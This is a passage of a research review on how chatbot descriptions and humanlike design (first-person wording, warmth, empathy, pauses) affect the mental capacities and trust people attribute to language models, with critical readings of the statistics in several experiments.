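| Anthropomorphism Questionnaire | One's own everyday thoughts and behaviour, now and in childhood | 20 statements; a 9-item version exists | Closer to intuitive reactions than the IDAQ | Half the full version is about childhood; not specific to chatbots |
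| Mental capacity ratings | What one system can do or feel | 18 capacities in 2007; later lists vary | Can separate planning from feeling | An overall average conceals the difference; the number of dimensions is disputed |
| Li and colleagues' short mind scale | A chatbot's mind, will, beliefs and emotions | 7 attributes, 1–7 | Quick, consistent, responds to the chatbot's behaviour | No items on thinking or planning; "a mind of its own" may reflect unpredictability |
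| BAAS | One's own behaviour towards chatbots | Statements in two factors | Designed for chatbots; adds to the prediction of trust | Self-reported; overlaps heavily with attribution; doesn't separate habit from belief |

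## How descriptions of a model change the mind people grant it, and their trust

Most people have heard a chatbot described before they see its thinking panel. A company may market it as a friend, a newspaper may report that it reasons, and a colleague may call it autocomplete. A common worry is that humanlike descriptions lead people to see a mind in the system and therefore trust it too much. Researchers can test whether descriptions change the mind people see by giving random groups different descriptions and comparing how they rate the system's mental capacities. It is much harder to test whether seeing a mind then raises trust, because researchers can't assign beliefs at random, and most of the evidence is correlational.

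### Three videos about language models

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how descriptions of a model affect people's views of it, in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who ran the hiring experiment. In November 2024, they recruited 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI or computer science. About a quarter watched a video that presented language models as machines, a quarter watched one that presented them as tools, and a quarter watched one that presented them as companions. The rest watched no video.

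The researchers based the videos on Dennett's three stances. The machine video explained how models produce text, the tool video explained which tasks they suit, and the companion video described models as possible social partners with agency and intentions. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had the same narrator, introduction, ending and account of how models learn from data.

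Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities. Chen and colleagues used factor analysis to sort the capacities into three groups, which they named cognitive, emotional and physiological. They also asked participants how humanlike language models are.

| Average rating (1–7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
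| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Humanlike | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each and did not change the physiological ones. Although the video was about companionship, it also made language models seem better at things like reasoning and remembering. The machine and tool videos had no reliable effect on the capacity ratings. Even after the companion video, the average emotional rating was far below the midpoint of 4, so the typical viewer still denied that language models have emotional capacities, but less firmly.

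The name "emotional" is misleading, because the five capacities the researchers picked from that group for a follow-up study were having free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness. The five from the cognitive group were reasoning, computing, knowing, remembering and having intelligence. In August 2025 the cognitive five averaged 5.22 and the emotional five 2.19. Most people evidently accept that a language model reasons and knows things, but reject a set of capacities that includes having thoughts. A panel labelled "Thinking" could suggest either set of capacities.

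Some viewers may have just repeated claims from the video. But when Chen and colleagues excluded the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, the difference remained. Viewers must therefore have drawn their own conclusions or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The researchers' aim was fairly easy to guess, since the video argued that language models can be companions and was followed by questions about their minds. Still, because participants were randomly assigned, this is good causal evidence that a description can change capacity ratings, and the effect appeared again in the follow-up with 604 new participants. Both studies measured the effect within minutes of the video, so how long it lasts is unknown.

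### More mind without more trust

Participants in the first study also answered one question, on a scale from 1 to 7, about how much they trusted the output of language models. The average was 4.31 among those who had watched the companion video and 4.77 among those who had watched the tool video, with the other two groups in between. The companion video therefore went with the lowest trust, even though it raised attributed mind the most. This is contrary to the common worry that people will trust a model more when they attribute more mind to it.

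The tool video explained what language models are good for, which could have raised trust without changing anyone's view of their minds, so this result does not show that seeing a mind in a model makes people more suspicious. Viewers of the tool video (5.39) and the machine video (5.15) also felt more confident than people who saw no video (4.70) that they could get a model to do what they wanted.

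The follow-up study measured reliance. Participants watched one of the same videos or none, then answered eight difficult either-or questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with an answer of about 100 words from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contained a contradiction. One, for example, included the claim that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, followed by the claim that diving there has been completely banned.

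People gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 75.8% after no video, 75.1% after the machine video and 74.4% after the tool video. These differences were not significant. However, each group gave about 1,200 answers, too few to reliably detect a difference of three or four points, which is about the size of the effect that visible reasoning had in the hiring experiment. Agreement is also a crude measure of reliance in this study because participants did not answer before seeing Theta's response, and some would have chosen the same option anyway.

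The machine video did change how people dealt with contradictions. Across all groups, agreement with Theta was 85% when its answer was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. Among people who had watched the machine video, agreement dropped from 87% to 57%, a significantly larger fall. The researchers had preregistered this comparison. They suggest that thinking of language models as machines may keep users vigilant.

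In this experiment, though, vigilance had no obvious benefit. Contradictory answers were as likely to be right as consistent ones, so rejecting more contradictory answers would not by itself make people's own answers more accurate. Vigilance would help with a real system if contradictions were a sign of mistakes.

Experience with the system may also weaken a description's effect. Some participants rated the capacities before using Theta to answer the questions, and others afterwards. The cognitive ratings averaged 5.83 before use and 5.41 after in the companion group, and 5.33 before and 4.79 after in the tool group. But the difference across all the groups was not significant. Half of Theta's answers also contradicted themselves, so most people's experience of a commercial chatbot would be less disillusioning.

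### Earlier work on metaphors

A description also creates expectations that the system may or may not meet. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues studied this in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020). In their main experiment, 140 people planned a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris with what they believed was a bot. Each was actually chatting with one of five trained customer-support workers, who did not know how the bot had been described.

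The description was a single sentence saying the bot was modelled after a certain kind of person. The researchers chose four kinds that differed in how competent and warm people find them: a trained professional travel assistant (competent and warm), a shrewd travel executive (competent but cold), a toddler (warm but not competent) and an inexperienced teenager (neither). A fifth group read no such description. Participants rated how usable they expected the bot to be, then rated its usability again after the conversation.

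| Average rating (1–5) | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the conversation | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |

People expected less of the bot when it was described as a toddler or a teenager, but then liked it better. Willingness to keep using it differed by about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for the effect of one sentence. Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, according to which people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. Under the competing assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so they would have given higher ratings to the bot described as a professional or an executive.

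The result depends on how well the bot performed. A person operated it, and almost anyone who can book flights competently will do better than users expect of a toddler. If the bot had lost the booking, the modest description might not have helped much. The size of the effect is also uncertain because each group had only about 28 people.

Modest descriptions also have a drawback, because people in another of the team's experiments were more interested in trying systems whose metaphors suggested competence and warmth. A company that calls its chatbot an expert may therefore attract more users but also disappoint more of them, as the "thinking" panel about expertise disappointed one of its readers.

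Göldi and Rietsche addressed this dilemma in 2024, pointing out that the usual advice to keep expectations low is of little use if only high expectations attract users. They presented the chatbot's intermediate reasoning as belief rather than knowledge, and as a result the chatbot met users' expectations better. They say that showing this reasoning allows "mindreading" in a semi-literal sense, since the user reads text the system generated on the way to its answer.

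These experiments show that descriptions can affect expectations and satisfaction. They provide little evidence about how much mind people attribute to a model, because Khadpe and colleagues asked about usability, warmth and willingness to use or help the bot, and Göldi and Rietsche's main finding is about expectations.

### "Decides" or "calculates"

Much humanlike language is less conspicuous than a metaphor comparing the whole system to a person, and consists of ordinary verbs. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether humanlike wording makes people trust a product more. They distinguished four kinds of wording: words for mental activity (the system knows, believes or decides), words for independent action (it monitors or chooses), biological metaphors (it has neurons) and words for communication (it tells the user things).

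The researchers invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two personal assistants or two drone systems. They wrote two pitches of fewer than 80 words for each product, one in humanlike language and one in mechanical language. Each of 954 participants saw the humanlike pitch for one product in a pair and the mechanical pitch for the other. They then answered one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more for their own use, and which would give its users better output. The researchers randomly varied which product got the humanlike pitch.

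People chose the humanlike version in 2,544 of 4,985 decisions (51.0%) about which version they would use, and in 50.9% of decisions about which would give better output. If the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the first figure would be about 49.6% to 52.4%, so a large general preference for humanlike wording is very unlikely.

Some products were exceptions. Across two rounds of the study, people tended to prefer the humanlike pitches for recommender systems and personal assistants. For drones, they preferred the mechanical pitches in the first round but not in the second, which used a different kind of humanlike wording.

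People's preference for humanlike descriptions seems to have depended more on the product than on the verbs used. In the first round, the pitches for recommenders and personal assistants used words for mental activity, and people chose the humanlike version 56.5% of the time. After the switch, the same kind of words described tutoring and shopping apps, and the share was 49.8%. The recommenders and assistants, now described with words for independent action, kept their advantage.

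The design makes small effects of wording hard to detect. Participants had to choose between two different products, and their comments show that they often chose for reasons other than the wording. One participant, choosing between two self-driving vehicles, would "trust AI more to transport goods than people". Many distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less damage.

Inie and colleagues also did not measure attributed mind. A result close to 50% could therefore mean that the wording did not change how much of a mind people saw in the products, or that it did but this did not affect trust. In the video experiment, the description did change the capacity ratings as intended, so the absence of higher trust is more informative.

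### Intelligence, experience and advice

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) studied existing differences between people instead of varying how the model was described. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 410 Americans, matched to the population in age and gender. Participants rated how much of a mind they thought ChatGPT had and decided whether to take its advice. About half did the ratings first.

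Participants rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten were related to intelligence, such as knowing, planning and reasoning, and ten to experience, such as fear, happiness and guilt. The average rating was 59.4 for intelligence and 12.3 for experience. On a separate question about conscious experience, also rated from 1 to 100, the average was 21.5 and 43% of participants gave the lowest rating.

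In each of 40 rounds, participants chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and could change their answer. This advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, so it was right only 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. When the advice differed from their first answer, which happened in 39% of rounds, participants switched 58% of the time. The researchers measured advice-taking by this switching rate. At the end, they also asked participants how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice on this task and in general.

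| Attribution | Compared with | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Advice-taking | Positive: about 4 more switches per 100 disagreements for every 10 points |
| Experience | Advice-taking | Negative: about 4 fewer switches per 100 disagreements for every 10 points |
| Consciousness | Advice-taking | Slightly negative (r = −0.10) |
| Consciousness | Stated trust on the task | Slightly positive (r = 0.11) |
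| Consciousness | Stated trust in general | Positive (r = 0.25) |

The figures for intelligence and experience come from a regression that included both, so each describes people who gave the same rating on the other. They need some care. Colombatto and colleagues report coefficients of 0.31 for intelligence and −1.04 for experience, which makes experience look three times as important. But the regression also included an interaction between the two, and the size of the coefficients and their margins of error suggests that the researchers did not centre the ratings first. In that case, −1.04 describes someone who gives ChatGPT an intelligence rating of zero, which the scale does not even allow. The printed interaction is 0.01, so the slope for someone with an average intelligence rating is

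−1.04 + 0.01 × 59.4 ≈ −0.45

The same calculation gives about +0.43 for intelligence at an average experience rating. These are the figures in the table multiplied by ten. Because the interaction is rounded to two decimals, the slope for experience could be from about −0.7 to −0.15. A separate analysis of the individual rounds also gave coefficients of almost equal size and opposite sign (0.44 and −0.45).

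The evidence is stronger for intelligence than for experience. Someone who thinks ChatGPT knows and remembers a lot has a good reason to follow its advice on a factual question. The link with experience had a p-value of 0.042, although a Bayesian version of the analysis supported it more strongly. Most participants rated ChatGPT's experience near the bottom of the scale, so the slope depends heavily on the minority who gave high ratings.

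In the main preregistered test, people who thought that ChatGPT might be conscious were not more inclined to follow its advice, at least on trivia about countries. The result was inconclusive with the planned 200 participants, so the researchers preregistered an extension to as many as 500 before exclusions. At that limit, they still could not tell whether there was a small negative correlation or none, but the data were about 50 times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one.

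People who saw more consciousness in the chatbot did say they trusted it more. The correlation with general trust was clear but modest, with consciousness ratings accounting for about 6% of the variation. Measuring only stated trust would have suggested that these people also rely on the chatbot more. Stated trust did correlate with advice-taking, at 0.58 for task-specific trust and 0.41 for general trust, but two correlated measures can still relate differently to a third, in this case consciousness ratings.

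These associations are all correlational, because the study did not vary what participants attributed to ChatGPT. The paper's title nonetheless refers to the "influence" of mental state attributions, and its conclusion is that attributing intelligence "enhanced" trust. The researchers' data on app use suggest another possible explanation. People who often used companion apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious and also took less of its advice. Perhaps these people want different things from a chatbot than others do, and would be less interested in its answers to factual questions, such as the population of Colombia, however conscious they thought it was. The associations may also depend on the task, as Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion might matter more when the advice is about a relationship.

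### Able, honest, or on the user's side

"Trust" can also mean several things. In 1995, organisational researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman divided it into three judgments. Ability is whether the other party can do the job, integrity is whether it follows acceptable principles such as honesty, and benevolence is whether it has one's interests at heart. A user might think a shopping assistant is excellent at comparing prices, doubt that it reveals which shops pay its maker, and be sure it does not care whether she saves money. Averaging her three judgments into one trust score would hide most of these differences.

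In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the three separately. In July 2026 they had 270 American Reddit users install a browser extension and read a post about updated COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant's panel beside it. Some participants saw only a summary of the post in the panel, while others also saw topic tags and a fact-check. About half of each group also saw a box headed "Why this analysis", which briefly explained the output. Claude drafted all the text in advance, and the researchers checked it.

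Like a reasoning summary, the box gives reasons for the output but does not show how the model produced it. It had almost no effect on how intelligent the assistant seemed (p = 0.77). In the full analysis, the 95% interval for the effect runs from roughly −0.25 to +0.15 standard deviations, so a substantial gain is unlikely. A quarter of the people who saw the box did not report having seen an explanation, which would have diluted any effect. The box also did not significantly raise anthropomorphism. Perceived benevolence was about 0.3 standard deviations higher with the box (p = 0.021), similar to the gain in trust from a summary in the law-school problems, but this difference was not significant after correction for testing several outcomes.

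The researchers assigned the panels at random, so these comparisons are causal. Their other findings are correlational. They measured perceived intelligence with five Godspeed word pairs, and anthropomorphism with four statements, such as "The AI assistant feels like a person" and "The AI assistant has its own intentions". The next table shows how strongly anthropomorphism was associated with each kind of trust, before and after controlling for perceived intelligence.

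| Kind of trust | Correlation with anthropomorphism | With intelligence held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.271 | 0.015 |
| Integrity | 0.265 | 0.071 |
| Benevolence | 0.479 | 0.335 |

With perceived intelligence held constant, people who saw the assistant as more like a person were more likely to think it was benevolent, but hardly more likely to think it was good at its job. Only the association with benevolence was significant. Perceived intelligence was associated with all three kinds of trust, most strongly with ability (0.651), then integrity (0.493) and benevolence (0.364).

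Part of this pattern may come from the wording of the questions. A person who rates the assistant as "knowledgeable" and "competent" on the intelligence scale will find it hard to deny that it "has good knowledge" on the ability scale. Benevolence overlaps with anthropomorphism in a similar way, because one of its statements is that the assistant "is concerned with helping me", and concern is a mental state. Someone who insists that software has no intentions can hardly agree with that statement, however useful they find the assistant. The statistical checks suggest that the scales measure different things, but they don't rule out some overlap.

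The split may help explain why the ChatGPT study got different results for stated trust and advice-taking. A participant asked how much she trusts ChatGPT in general may partly be thinking about whether it means well, which matters little when the question is whether Colombia has more people than Germany. Colombatto and colleagues did not measure benevolence, so this is a guess.

### What one sitting cannot show

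The Reddit study also illustrates why a correlation between ratings does not show that anthropomorphism causes trust. People who saw the assistant as more like a person also had more confidence in its ability, with a correlation of 0.27, which is highly significant in a sample of 270. If Mao and colleagues had not asked about intelligence, they could easily have concluded that making an assistant more humanlike makes it seem more capable.

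But perceived intelligence correlated at 0.382 with anthropomorphism and at 0.650 with ability. If that were the only reason why the other two went together, their correlation would be

0.382 × 0.650 ≈ 0.25

This accounts for nearly all of the 0.27. Readers impressed by the summary could have given higher ratings on both scales without either judgment affecting the other.

The same calculation for benevolence gives only 0.19, well below the observed 0.48, so perceived intelligence does not explain that correlation. A factor the survey did not measure still might. For example, a reader who agrees with what the assistant says about vaccines might warm to it and rate it slightly higher both for seeming like a person and for having her interests in mind, while a reader annoyed by the same text might rate it lower on both. Across 270 people, this would produce a correlation even if nobody's trust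 depended on how much the assistant seemed like a person.

The influence could also run the other way. The reader might first decide that the assistant is on her side, and then agree more readily that it has intentions. Participants answered all the questions in one survey after seeing the panel once, so the data would look the same in either case. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend varying capability and humanlike presentation separately and taking the measurements at different times.

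Randomly assigning descriptions can show that a description changed trust, but not that it did so by changing how much mind people attribute to the model. If the companion video had raised trust, for example, the increase might have come from its friendly tone. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate rating, would not settle the matter, because researchers assign the video but not viewers' ratings of the model's mind, and other factors may affect both those ratings and trust. A stronger test would use several descriptions that raise attributed mind by different amounts but are otherwise similar, then check whether trust and reliance increase along with attributed mind.

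## Making a chatbot behave more like a person: large experiments

Telling people beforehand that a language model is a companion changes what they think of its mind, but most users form their impression by talking to it. Researchers can vary these conversations too, because a system prompt, a few lines of hidden instructions, can make the same model chatty or curt. None of the experiments below tested a thinking panel, but they varied things that panels often contain, such as first-person wording, pauses, sympathy and signs of competence. Google, which sells chatbots, employed or funded researchers on all of the experiments.

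### A chat about food in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in total. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for four to five minutes about everyday subjects such as favourite foods and cooking mishaps. The system prompt instructed the chatbot to have a friendly conversation and not to claim that it had a body or emotions or was human.

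Participants then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on ten attributes: how humanlike, competent, intelligent, warm, conscious, moral and empathetic it seemed, and whether it seemed to have a soul, a personality and feelings. About 68% chose one of the two highest ratings for humanlike, 75% for conscious, 78% for empathetic and 90% for intelligent.

The average humanlike rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers formed these two groups after seeing the scores, which guaranteed a gap, and most countries had only 100 participants. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently, as may have happened with the Chinese and European samples for the empathy questionnaire. The researchers suggest in the paper's introduction that Japanese traditions of attributing spirit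 to objects may make people more willing to accept humanlike AI, but Japan was in the lower group.

### Conversation flow, and the 75% who chose "conscious"

The researchers also asked participants what made them feel they were, or were not, talking to a human. A Gemini model sorted the answers by theme. Conversation flow came up in 32.1% of them, understanding the user's perspective in 24.4%, response speed in 22.5% and authenticity in 18.4%. Only 8.8% mentioned intelligence, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, intentions or a soul. These percentages are rough, since two researchers who coded 100 of the answers by hand often disagreed (average kappa 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

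Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that people anthropomorphise chatbots mainly because of how the chatbots converse, not because people perceive a conscious being. But the question asked for signs, and nobody can observe consciousness directly. A woman who recognises her sister on the phone will mention the voice, although she has no doubt that her sister is conscious. Participants could likewise cite the flow of the conversation and still conclude that the chatbot is conscious, and three-quarters of these participants did choose the conscious side of the scale when the researchers asked.

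That figure may be misleading too, because people may call a chatbot conscious just for being lively and responsive. When Colombatto and colleagues asked specifically about conscious experience, 43% gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating.

### Four versions of the same chatbot

For the second experiment, the team recruited 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied two sets of features:

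- **Design characteristics:** a human name and a human emoji instead of a robot one, informal language, emojis, messages of varying length, and response times that imitated human pauses.
- **Conversational sociability:** warmth, empathy, follow-up questions, and a personality adapted to the user's style.

Each participant talked to a version with both sets of features, only one set, or neither. Compared with the version that had neither, the design features raised the humanlike rating by 0.21 points, the social features by 0.18, and both together by 0.39, or about a third of a standard deviation. The combined effect is the sum of the two separate effects, so the two sets did not reinforce each other.

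A chatbot called Alex that paused, used emojis and asked friendly questions seemed more like a person. Its ratings rose on seven of the ten attributes, but not on intelligence, competence or consciousness.

To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers gave each participant 100 points that they could exchange for money. Participants chose how many to send to the AI, the researchers tripled that number, and the AI decided how many to return. People sent almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (p = 0.97). With about 600 people per version, the result rules out an increase of more than roughly 0.12 standard deviations. Trust as measured by questionnaire did not rise significantly either.

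However, the game measures trust in the AI's generosity. Participants knew that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, so sending it points meant trusting it to be generous anyway. A user who accepts a chatbot's advice on how long to boil an egg doesn't need it to be generous, so the game can't show whether humanlike design makes people accept more wrong answers.

Engagement did increase, with people writing about a quarter of a standard deviation more to the most humanlike version. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot's wordiness, because people answered longer messages with longer ones. People could do this without seeing the chatbot as more of a person, so a company that uses word counts to measure attachment may be misled.

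### Brazil and Japan

Some effects differed between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design led people to write more, be more willing to use the chatbot again, be more inclined to see it as a friend and report more trust in it. In Japan, the version with the design features but without the added warmth lowered willingness to use the chatbot again, friendship ratings and reported trust. The paper's main conclusion is that the effects of humanlike design depend on culture, and that rules for AI should take this into account.

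The evidence for these differences between countries is much weaker than the evidence that trust did not rise overall. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the effect on the humanlike rating. Six countries, three humanlike versions and nine measures of engagement and trust also allow 162 comparisons, of which about eight would be significant by chance. The researchers call the country results exploratory. They had written an analysis plan, but an upload problem kept them from registering it before they collected the data. The contrast between Brazil and Japan justifies a larger study in those two countries, but does not yet justify designing different chatbots for them.

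### A chatbot that agrees to go for a run

Ibrahim and colleagues tested a much more drastic change. They listed 14 humanlike behaviours in four categories: claims to be a person (including the use of "I"), claims to have a body, expressions of internal states such as desires, and relationship-building such as empathy. They also measured how often ordinary chatbots behave this way. Four chatbots from 2024 each had 960 conversations with a simulated user, and three language models judged their replies.

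The four chatbots behaved similarly. Only two behaviours, using the first person and affirming the user's feelings or opinions, appeared in more than half of each chatbot's messages. Humanlike behaviours were most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange, so a single-question test would have missed those appearances. The counts for empathy are uncertain because even human raters barely agreed on what qualified.

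The researchers then tested whether these behaviours affect real people. They assigned 1,101 people to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the prompt for the high-frequency version, they told the model that it was sentient and had a body, emotions and a personal history, and that it should agree if a user asked it to go for a run. In the prompt for the low-frequency version, they told it not to use the word "I", claim to have feelings or express empathy.

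| Average rating (1–5) | High-frequency version | Low-frequency version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 4.20 | 3.71 | 0.49 |
| Humanlike | 3.99 | 3.01 | 0.98 |
| Conscious | 3.83 | 3.23 | 0.60 |
| Lifelike | 3.97 | 3.06 | 0.91 |
| All four | 4.00 | 3.25 | 0.75 |

The paper describes the overall score as 14.9% higher, which is the difference divided by the five points of the scale. (4.00 is 23% more than 3.25.) A clearer way to express the effect is to pair each of the 565 people in the high-frequency group with each of the 536 in the low-frequency group, and count how often the first gave the higher score. The test statistic U is this count, with ties counted as half:

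213,636 / (565 × 536) = 0.71

A randomly chosen person from the high-frequency group would therefore give a higher score than one from the other group about 71% of the time. Expressed as a rank-biserial correlation, where 0 means no difference, this is 2 × 0.705 − 1 = 0.41.

The effect is large, but the low-frequency chatbot was more reserved than ordinary assistants, and the high-frequency one made claims that they mostly avoid. No group talked to Gemini without a prompt making it more or less humanlike, so the experiment cannot show how much the humanlike behaviour raised the ratings and how much the restrictions lowered them. It also changed all the behaviours at once, so a company that wanted its chatbot to seem less human would not know whether to remove its expressions of sympathy, its use of "I" or its claims to childhood memories.

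The low-frequency version was instructed never to claim sentience, yet its average rating for "conscious" was still slightly above the neutral midpoint of 3. This supports the suspicion that some people use the word to mean "responsive".

### AnthroScore, an indirect measure

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked participants to describe the chatbot in a short paragraph. They scored these texts with a method from *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024), which was developed to study descriptions of technology in research papers and news headlines. The idea is that people's wording may reveal how they see a system even when nobody asks them about it.

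The method blanks out each mention of the chatbot and has a language model estimate which words would fit the gap. In "___ was patient with me", a word like "she" fits well, while "___ crashed twice" is more likely to begin with "it". The score for a sentence compares the total probability of human pronouns with that of non-human ones:

A = ln(P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns))

A score of 0 means that both kinds of pronouns are equally likely, and a score of 1 means that human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely as the other kind. A text's score is the average over its sentences.

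In descriptions of the high-frequency chatbot, human pronouns were, at the median, four times as likely as non-human ones, compared with three times as likely for the low-frequency chatbot. Human pronouns therefore had 80% and 75%, respectively, of the combined probability of the two kinds.

The effect was much smaller than in the questionnaire. The same calculation with the published U gives

158,699 / (565 × 536) = 0.52

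so a person from the high-frequency group would have the higher AnthroScore only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for no difference and 71% for the questionnaire. The paper reports this result as significant (p < 0.05), but with these group sizes, p would be about 0.17. The two figures would fit together if the method could not score some descriptions, for example because they never mentioned the chatbot in a usable way. The groups would then be smaller, and a p-value just under 0.05 would correspond to about 53%.

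There are several possible reasons for the gap. A paragraph of three or four sentences gives a noisy score. People may also agree with a word like "lifelike" on a questionnaire but not think of it on their own. And both versions may have scored high because people praise software in words they mostly use for each other, such as "friendly" and "helpful". In a random sample of sentences about technical systems, mostly from research papers, Cheng and colleagues found an average score of −3.28, meaning non-human pronouns were about 27 times as likely as human ones.

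AnthroScore measures how a sentence presents a system, which can differ from what the writer believes. One of the high-scoring examples in the 2024 paper is "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes". The writer denies that the models think, but the sentence would make just as much sense if it were about careless students. The method also depends on the English distinction between "he" or "she" and "it", so researchers could not apply it unchanged to answers in Hindi or Japanese.

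### Warmth makes it human, competence makes it trusted

The experiments described so far changed many features together. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a few traits separately in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. The 115 participants, mostly young adults around the University of Southern California, each had 18 short exchanges with a Gemini 2.0 chatbot.

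For 58 participants, the system prompt set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal, in all nine combinations. For the other 57, it did the same with cognitive empathy (understanding another person's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings). After every two exchanges, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7. The table shows how the ratings changed when a trait went from minimal to maximal.

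| Trait | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant change | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant change |

Warmth affected human-likeness more than twice as much as it affected trust. Competence strongly affected trust but had no detectable effect on human-likeness; the published test implies that average human-likeness ratings for any two levels of competence differed by at most about a quarter of a point. Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels, so making an already friendly chatbot friendlier would add little.

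Neither competence nor its interaction with warmth (p = 0.15) had a significant effect on human-likeness. The main results therefore do not support the claims in the paper's discussion section that the most humanlike chatbots were both capable and kind, and that warmth without competence made a chatbot seem less human.

The two kinds of empathy are also less cleanly separated than the table suggests. The prompt for cognitive empathy raised ratings of cognitive empathy by 0.31 points, less than the 0.46 points by which the prompt for affective empathy raised them. But the cognitive empathy prompt raised perceived competence by 0.80 points. Participants may have trusted this chatbot more because it answered their questions better, whether or not they felt understood.

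Participants also saw friendly and unfriendly versions one after another, which makes the differences more noticeable than they would be to someone using a single product. Each exchange was one question and one reply of at most eight sentences, so the study measured first impressions.

Topic also mattered. People who asked about relationships or a healthy lifestyle rated the chatbot about 0.7 points more human than those who asked about biology or American history, but trusted it about the same. The first group may have been more inclined to see the chatbot as a person, or the model may have written more personally about personal subjects, as the chatbots did in Ibrahim and colleagues' simulated conversations.

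### "I" or "the system"

Anthropic's two sample summaries for the same arithmetic problem differ in whether they use "I". Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pronoun matters by itself in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*. They reanalysed part of the data from their larger 2024 experiment, covering 1,485 American adults from four generations. Participants clicked through 20 prepared questions on health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. The answers were scripted, and all were accurate. For half the participants, each answer began with "Here's what I found", and for the other half with "Here's what the system found". Half of each group also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud.

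The pronoun made no significant difference to how humanlike or accurate the system seemed. The voice raised the anthropomorphism score by about half a point out of a possible 25 and made the answers seem slightly more accurate. The researchers point out that people may have stopped reading an opening line that they saw 20 times. The answers themselves were also the same, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a panel written entirely in the first person, with phrases such as "I need to be careful here".

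Age made more difference than the voice. Generation Z, then aged 18 to 26, scored 1.1 points below the average for anthropomorphism and found the answers less accurate and the system less trustworthy. The youngest adults in the ten-country experiment were also less inclined than middle-aged ones to see the chatbot as humanlike. But Baby Boomers, aged 58 to 77, scored above average for anthropomorphism and still rated the answers as less accurate than average, which suggests that seeing a system as humanlike doesn't automatically make people believe it.

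The anthropomorphism score included a rating for competence, so it mixes the two impressions that Kadambi and colleagues found to be largely separate. Participants' explanations suggest why competence may not make a system seem more human on average. When asked whether the system was like a real person, one participant said yes because "the information was accurate and had its stats", while another said no "due to the exact answers". If precision seems human to some people and mechanical to others, their ratings will tend to cancel out.

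### Seeming capable and seeming like someone

In a thinking panel, a list of correct-looking steps mainly makes the model seem capable, while "that must have been hard for you" makes it seem like a companion. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, the emotional panel raised warmth, while the expertise panel raised understanding and trust. "Wait, let me check that" could give both impressions, because it suggests a careful method and sounds like a person hesitating.

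In these experiments, competence added a great deal to trust, while humanlike style added little or nothing. A dry, impersonal panel that lists five plausible steps towards a wrong answer could therefore be more misleading than a chatty one. Critics often object to the "hmm" and the "I" on the grounds that they make a machine sound human and so lead people to place undeserved trust in it. Removing the first person from a panel would make the product seem less like a person, but it would not necessarily make users more careful.

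The two impressions are not fully independent, though. In Kadambi and colleagues' study, maximal competence also made the chatbot seem 0.86 points warmer, and warmth raised trust somewhat. The balance could also differ when a user wants comfort or personal advice, because feeling cared for may be a reason to follow the chatbot's recommendations. The conversations in the six-country experiment were about everyday subjects, and the trust game that followed was unrelated to them.

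More than a fifth of the people in the ten-country study mentioned response speed when explaining why the chatbot did or did not seem human. But the second experiment changed the response timing together with the name, the emojis and the informal language, so its results cannot show what the pauses contributed.

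## A worked design for a study of thinking displays

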